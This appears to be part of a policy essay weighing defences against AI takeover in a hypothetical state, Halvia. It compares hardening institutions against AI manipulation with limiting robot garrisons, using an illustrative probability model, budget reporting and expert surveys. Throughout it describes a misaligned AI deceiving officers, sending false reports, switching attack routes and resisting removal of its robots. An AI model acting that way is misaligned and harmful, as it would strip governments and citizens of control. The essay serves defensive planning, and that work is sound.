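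A geographic lock would help if the AI fooled both officers anyway. The drones couldn't fire inside the capital unless the speaker of parliament also agreed to lift the lock, and the speaker would probably know who was guarding the building. The AI might then give up on the drones and send its false report to the human garrison, whose rifles have no such lock.

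## How should limited money and effort be divided?

Blocking one route achieves little if the AI can take the other, as it could in Halvia once a lock had stopped the drones. The value of each defence therefore depends on how the routes interact, when each route becomes usable and what the defence costs. At present these factors favour spending most of the money on hardening institutions. Limiting robot garrisons takes political effort more than money, and that effort has to come early.

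### A small model

The numbers in this model are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose a misaligned AI is trying to seize Halvia. It has a 0.10 chance of succeeding by the replacement route and a 0.30 chance by the manipulation route. Halvia has the resources to halve only one of these chances.

If the AI knows which route is better and tries only that one, it will choose manipulation, and the risk is 0.30. Halving the chance of replacement changes nothing, because the AI wasn't going to use robots. Halving the chance of manipulation cuts the risk to 0.15. Halving it again would bring the chance of manipulation down to 0.075, but the AI would then switch to robots, so the risk would fall only to 0.10.

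The AI might instead try both routes, with independent chances of success. Halvia is then safe only if both attempts fail, so the risk is 1 − (0.90 × 0.70) = 0.37. Halving the chance that replacement succeeds lowers the risk to 0.335, and halving the chance that manipulation succeeds lowers it to 0.235.

In the third case, manipulation is a step towards replacement, because the AI has to persuade officials to deploy the robots it will later control. Suppose the AI has a 30% chance of getting the robots deployed and, once deployed, they have a 50% chance of being enough to seize the state. The risk is then 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15, or 15%, and halving either probability halves it.

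| How the AI uses the routes | Risk at the start | After halving the robot risk | After halving the manipulation risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the better route | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Tries both independently | 0.37 | 0.335 | 0.235 |
| Needs manipulation to get robots | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.075 |

Which defence Halvia should fund first depends on cost and on whether manipulation and replacement are alternative routes to takeover or successive steps. If they are alternatives and the AI tries both, halving manipulation lowers the risk by 0.135 and halving replacement lowers it by 0.035, so hardening institutions is better value unless it costs about four times as much as restricting weapons. If they are successive steps, Halvia should start with whichever is cheaper to halve.

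*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) gives a general rule for dividing money between defences against the successive steps of a catastrophe. It treats the chance of extinction as the product of three chances: that a catastrophe starts, that it becomes global, and that it then kills everyone. Halving any of the three halves the total, so the paper advises funders to work on the chance they can halve the most times with their money. A chance close to 1 is usually a poor target because it is hard to halve. Each layer of defence also gets more expensive to improve once the easy work is done, so a large budget should cover all the layers, while a small one may run out before a second layer becomes worth funding. The analysis leaves out interactions between layers, which could matter in Halvia because slow checks on orders create pressure to automate.

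### Would an AI really switch routes?

The best evidence that attackers switch methods when one is blocked comes from terrorism. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) analysed quarterly data on international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, but kidnappings, other hostage-takings and assassinations rose. *Metal detectors and security screenings*, a review by the US Justice Department's CrimeSolutions, cites a later analysis of five studies in which tighter airport security was associated with about 6.8 more non-hijacking attacks per period. Four of the five studies used data from the same two decades, so their results may not apply well to modern airports.

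Terrorists could learn from one another's failures over twenty years, whereas an AI that failed once might not get a second attempt. But the AI could plan more carefully, and would presumably notice which route its target had left open. The first row of the table is therefore a serious possibility, and weapons limits on their own look worst in that row.

In the same data, however, metal detectors reduced attacks on diplomats as well as hijackings, and Enders and Sandler conclude that some kinds of attack rise and fall together. One measure can then reduce both kinds, as it would if an AI had to manipulate people to get its robots.

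### Which route opens first?

The manipulation route uses existing soldiers, so an AI can take it without new hardware as soon as it can deceive or persuade the right people. The replacement route isn't available until machines can do soldiers' work. Cotra and Lee's estimates for complete independence from human labour, a much higher bar, range from under ten years to fifty.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* expects AI to transform physical production in stages. It points out that a faster transformation would let AI overthrow humanity sooner, since many routes to takeover require new infrastructure under AI control. In the first stage, AI systems direct human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the next stage, robot factories need no human labour. The paper estimates that these factories could copy themselves about once a year using current physical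 technology, with AI doing all the mental work. This order suggests that an AI would at first need human labour, which it would have to obtain through manipulation or payment.

The gap between the stages might be short. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues that an AI able to do mental work could soon do physical work too, because the machinery it needs is relatively easy to build. It estimates that physical output would then double roughly every year instead of every few decades. If Halvia had 300 capable robots and the number doubled annually, it would have 4,800 after four years, more than the four thousand that seized its capital. After seven years the robots would outnumber its army of thirty thousand. But annual doubling assumes that the problems Lee raises with robot hands, repairs and slow adoption have been overcome.

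Current drone purchases are a poor guide to the date. In October 2026 Hegseth spoke of "hundreds of thousands of one-way attack systems this year" and millions later, according to Military Times' *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (2026). The US Army plans to spend $1 billion on about 340,000 small drones over two years, or roughly $3,000 each. Drones this cheap can't hold a building, so it would be more useful to count the machines that can, and how many of them run on the same AI model.

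If one route to takeover opens later than the other, work on its defence can't necessarily start later. Suppose manipulation becomes practical in three years and hardening takes five. Halvia is then already two years late. If robots become practical in ten years and a working limit takes eight, Halvia has to start on the limit within two years. These dates are invented, but the same subtraction is the right one for real estimates.

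### What can a country catch up on later?

If Halvia puts off hardening for a year, it is exposed for that year but can still install the same signatures and call-back rules afterwards. Some losses would last longer. A staff that has let an AI write its summaries for five years may have nobody left who can write them from the raw reports. If the AI has already won the president's trust, a new checking procedure won't undo that.

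Putting off a weapons limit is harder to repair. Once Halvia has replaced the human garrison in its capital with robots, recruiting and training a new garrison will take years. Robot factories and their workers will also depend on further orders. In the worst case, the AI that runs the robots will be able to resist their removal.

American budget politics may have provided some extra time. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted about $50 billion for robotic systems from a separate reconciliation package that has since stalled, and that officials had warned they might defer some priorities to fiscal year 2028. Beinart's *Coons* (2026) reports that in November Senator Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, expected a final defence budget closer to $1 trillion than to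 the $1.5 trillion requested.

The form of the money matters too, because legislators vote on ordinary defence funding every year and can attach conditions each time, such as a cap on how many armed machines may run on one model. Under the original request, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group could have taken up to five years to spend its nearly $54 billion, as Task & Purpose's *Pentagon's drone strategy calls for putting $54 billion DAWG in the fight* reports. The Senate Appropriations Committee has instead put nearly $69 billion of the administration's one-off requests, for drones and much else, into the ordinary defence bill.

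### How much could extra effort achieve?

A global ban looks like a bad investment for a small funder. Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report* advises philanthropists not to concentrate on a legally binding ban. It recommends research on strategic risks, such as the effect of autonomous systems on nuclear stability, and *confidence-building measures*, modest steps that make rival armed forces less likely to misread each other. It suggests starting with the few countries most likely to build the weapons, perhaps two at a time. The outcome in Geneva, where a single country could block an agreement, supports this advice.

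The advice applies less to limits that a country sets for itself, which don't require other countries to agree. Forethought considers such rules more achievable than they look, because the annual American defence and intelligence bills have to pass and can include provisions that would never pass alone. It also expects scandals and crises to create chances to pass rules that have already been drafted. Military use of general-purpose AI is an obvious subject for such a draft, since no specific rules govern it.

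Limits on autonomous weapons face strong opposing pressure. At the October event Hegseth told officials, "I want you to tell me which rules can be signed away." The administration has requested $53.6 billion for drones, more than five thousand times the $10 million that funders of AI safety research might consider a substantial grant. Spending on that scale gives contractors, commanders and legislators reasons to oppose limits. Weapons limits are therefore neglected partly because they are hard to win, so a funder shouldn't treat the neglect purely as a reason to fund work on them.

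Hardening has the opposite problem, because armies already pay for secure communications to protect themselves from human enemies. A private grant for digital signatures would therefore add almost nothing. Extra money would go further on work that existing budgets don't cover, most obviously the missing test of whether a capable AI could mislead a whole staff over several weeks, run with and without the proposed checks. The test would probably cost far less than replacing an army's radios.

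The two defences also need different resources. Hardening takes money, equipment and training time. Requiring the capital's garrison to be human takes votes and political favours, plus the continuing cost of the soldiers. So a legislature could pass that rule and fund better checks in the same bill. A small campaigning group faces a harder choice, because its few specialists can't work on both.

### The case for starting with weapons

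Under the starting numbers, hardening is the better investment because a takeover using robots has only a 0.10 chance of success. That chance could rise steeply as robots spread. If it reached 0.60 while the chance for manipulation stayed at 0.30, an AI that chose the route more likely to succeed would use robots, and halving the manipulation risk would not reduce the overall risk. If the AI tried both routes, the overall risk would be 0.72. Halving the robot risk would lower that to 0.51, while halving the manipulation risk would lower it only to 0.66. Anyone who expects capable robots within a decade should therefore give weapons limits more weight than today's risks would justify.

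Supporters of restricting autonomous weapons can add that human soldiers give some protection even after other defences fail, because an AI that has deceived a minister must still get the soldiers to act.

A limit can also be narrower than a general ban. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) focuses on weapons that use AI for targeting or battlefield decisions and leaves out older automatic systems. A limit aimed at takeover could be even narrower and cover only machines that can control people and buildings near the seat of government.

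The main weakness of a limit on autonomous weapons is that an AI might persuade the government to repeal it. Without any hardening of human institutions, the limit may last only until the AI needs it removed.

### The case for starting with institutions

Hardening institutions addresses the route to AI takeover that is probably open first, and it also protects the decision to buy robots, so it helps in every row of the table. Halvia can start without waiting for its neighbour, and it loses little military strength if it keeps the slow checks away from the border.

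Hardening institutions would also be worthwhile even if AI takeover never came close to happening. A call-back rule that stops an AI would also stop a foreign spy or a fraudster, and an independent check on the target database might have caught the mistake about the school in Minab. Sceptics about takeover could vote for these measures because of these other benefits, which makes the measures easier to pass and to keep.

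How far hardening can reduce the risk is much less certain. The available checks do little to protect a leader who has trusted an AI for years, and AIs could keep getting better at persuasion after the cheap checks are in place. If the best hardening could only reduce the manipulation risk from 0.30 to 0.25, the total risk from an AI that tries both routes would fall from 0.37 to 0.325. Halving the robot risk instead would reduce the total risk nearly as much.

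### Measures that cover both routes

A government that can't tell which row of the table applies might prefer measures that work in all of them. Suppose two-person consent, caps on how much force one model can control, and outside audits together cut each route's chance of success by a fifth. The risk falls from 0.30 to 0.24 if the AI picks one route, from 0.37 to about 0.30 if it tries both, and from 0.15 to 0.096 if it needs manipulation to get robots. In the first two cases, this lowers the overall risk more than halving the robot risk would. It never lowers it more than halving the manipulation risk would, but it leaves the AI no unprotected route to switch to.

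Such measures also protect against human plotters. Forethought considers the misuse of government AI about as important as misalignment, and says far fewer people work on misuse. If that is right, the first capable people to take it up could make an unusually large difference.

One reader of Forethought's coup study objected to counting this as a benefit. Suppose a human takeover would be a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, and would prevent one by ending the race between developers. Then anyone who puts the chance of AI takeover above 10 per cent should see a human coup as an improvement, and money spent on preventing coups would be wasted or even harmful.

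The argument fails if coups make AI takeover more likely, and there are good reasons to think they would. A reply in the same discussion points out that plotters would train AI to hide its loyalties and defeat audits, put it into the army without proper safeguards, and follow its plans without fully understanding them. A misaligned AI could also "divide and rule", offering power to ambitious people and gaining influence with each bargain. A coup in one country would not end an international race either.

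However, some measures reduce one danger while increasing the other. For example, merging all advanced AI work into one national project might reduce the risk of misalignment by ending competition, but make it easier for a small group to seize power.

### If neither defence would hold

Some people would put all this money and effort elsewhere, because they think an AI far cleverer than its opponents would get past any of these defences. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that countries should build an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere. They expect countries will need to use it for a long halt. They judge all the alternatives they examine unacceptably dangerous, including relying on defensive technology, which they reject partly because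 some weapons, such as engineered diseases, seem much easier to make than to defend against.

In the discussion Kokotajlo started about *AI 2027*, Abram Demski argues more generally that a superintelligence would probably find a better method of attack than any people can imagine, so blocking the methods on a list may not help. Kokotajlo thinks the world could tolerate misalignment in weaker AIs but not in the most powerful ones.

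The model can include this view if we add *q*, the chance that a misaligned AI makes an attempt at all, which every figure so far has assumed to be 1. The total risk is *q* multiplied by the risk in the table, so halving *q* halves the total in every row. For a vastly superior AI, the chances of success might be 0.90 by robots and 0.95 by manipulation. The risk if it tries both is then 0.995, and an expensive programme that reduced manipulation to 0.85 would only lower it to 0.985. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would advise spending money on the step that funders can still halve, which here is *q*. Alignment research and a halt would both reduce *q*.

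This argument is strong for the most capable AI that anyone might build, but less capable systems will come first. The staff software that armies use now is not vastly superior to its users, and the next two generations may not be either. Defences that eventually fail could still stop an earlier takeover attempt, and that failed attempt would do more than written arguments to persuade governments that the danger was real.

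Kokotajlo and Tom Davidson disagree mainly about how long that period lasts. Kokotajlo fears that trustworthy AIs six months behind a misaligned leading AI would lose to it. He would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of the frontier, but he expects that making an AI trustworthy would delay a company by more than that. Davidson considers a six-month lag tolerable, because an AI would need years to roll out the physical infrastructure for a takeover. This is a good reply to the worry about the replacement route, but it doesn't address manipulation, which uses an army that already exists. Kokotajlo accepts that slower progress in AI would leave more room for defences.

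Barnett and Scher list drawbacks of a halt, including that it would be hard to implement and that it isn't a complete strategy, since someone would still have to work out how to build safe AI, possibly over decades. Meanwhile, armies would presumably go on using the models they had. A government enforcing a halt would also have to trust its inspectors' reports and know that its orders had reached the right people. Some hardening would therefore be useful even to people who put nearly all their hope in a halt.

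### What expert surveys say

Surveys of AI experts give little help with this choice. In a recent one, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks in three rounds, with each expert seeing the others' answers between rounds. For each risk, the experts estimated the chance of catastrophe by 2030, meaning more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to things like democracy. They gave one estimate for a world that carries on as usual and another for a world that takes practical, cost-effective precautions.

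| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Both routes to takeover, manipulation and robot armies, fall mostly in the first row, because "dangerous capabilities" includes harm that an AI could also cause through misalignment. The second row, "weapons and cyberattacks", covers people who use AI as a tool. The result therefore can't be read as a tie between manipulation and robots.

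Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they also didn't ask which precautions would work or how much those would cost, so a funder can't tell from their ranking of dangers where the next million would do the most good. Their percentages may be too high, since specialists in a danger tend to give larger estimates than people with a record of accurate forecasting.

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) had 53 specialists rate technical research areas by importance and by how much $10 million could achieve in two years. Tests of deception, scheming and persuasion came third among 105 areas, with 4.75 out of 5 for importance and 4.25 for tractability, but only four people rated that area. Several kinds of security engineering, including access control and supply chain protection, scored high on importance but needed more money or time. This fits the guess that a small grant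 should go to testing how well AI can deceive staff, while governments pay for secure equipment. But O'Brien and colleagues deliberately left out policy and institutions, so the specialists did not compare a weapons limit with a two-person rule.

The closest match is Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, in which 107 specialists said how they felt about funding each of 53 policy goals. They answered in October and November 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Rethink Priorities shares the results only on request. Someone could repeat the survey with the two defences on the list.

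### What should change a reasonable person's mind?

The disagreement between these positions is mostly about facts, and some of the facts are within reach.

- **How well hardening works.** If an AI misled a well-protected staff almost as often as an unprotected one, money should move from hardening to weapons limits, which don't require every officer to see through a deception. If the checks stopped most attempts, the case for putting institutions first would be much stronger.
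- **How many capable robots run on one model.** A country should treat limits as urgent when a single model is about to control enough machines to hold its capital. A million cheap attack drones at a distant front would be a weaker reason.
- **Whether officials ask for robots because an AI advised it.** Evidence of this would suggest that the routes are successive steps, and the cheaper defence should come first.
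- **Whether audits can find hidden goals.** Reliable audits would strengthen the case for shared measures.
- **How fast the strongest AIs pull ahead.** If each new system outclassed the last so completely that older models and human experts could no longer check its work, both defences would lose most of their value, and effort should move to alignment or to a halt.
- **What a law would cost.** If legislators were ready to require a human garrison as part of a bill that had to pass anyway, even someone who ranked weapons limits last should take the offer.
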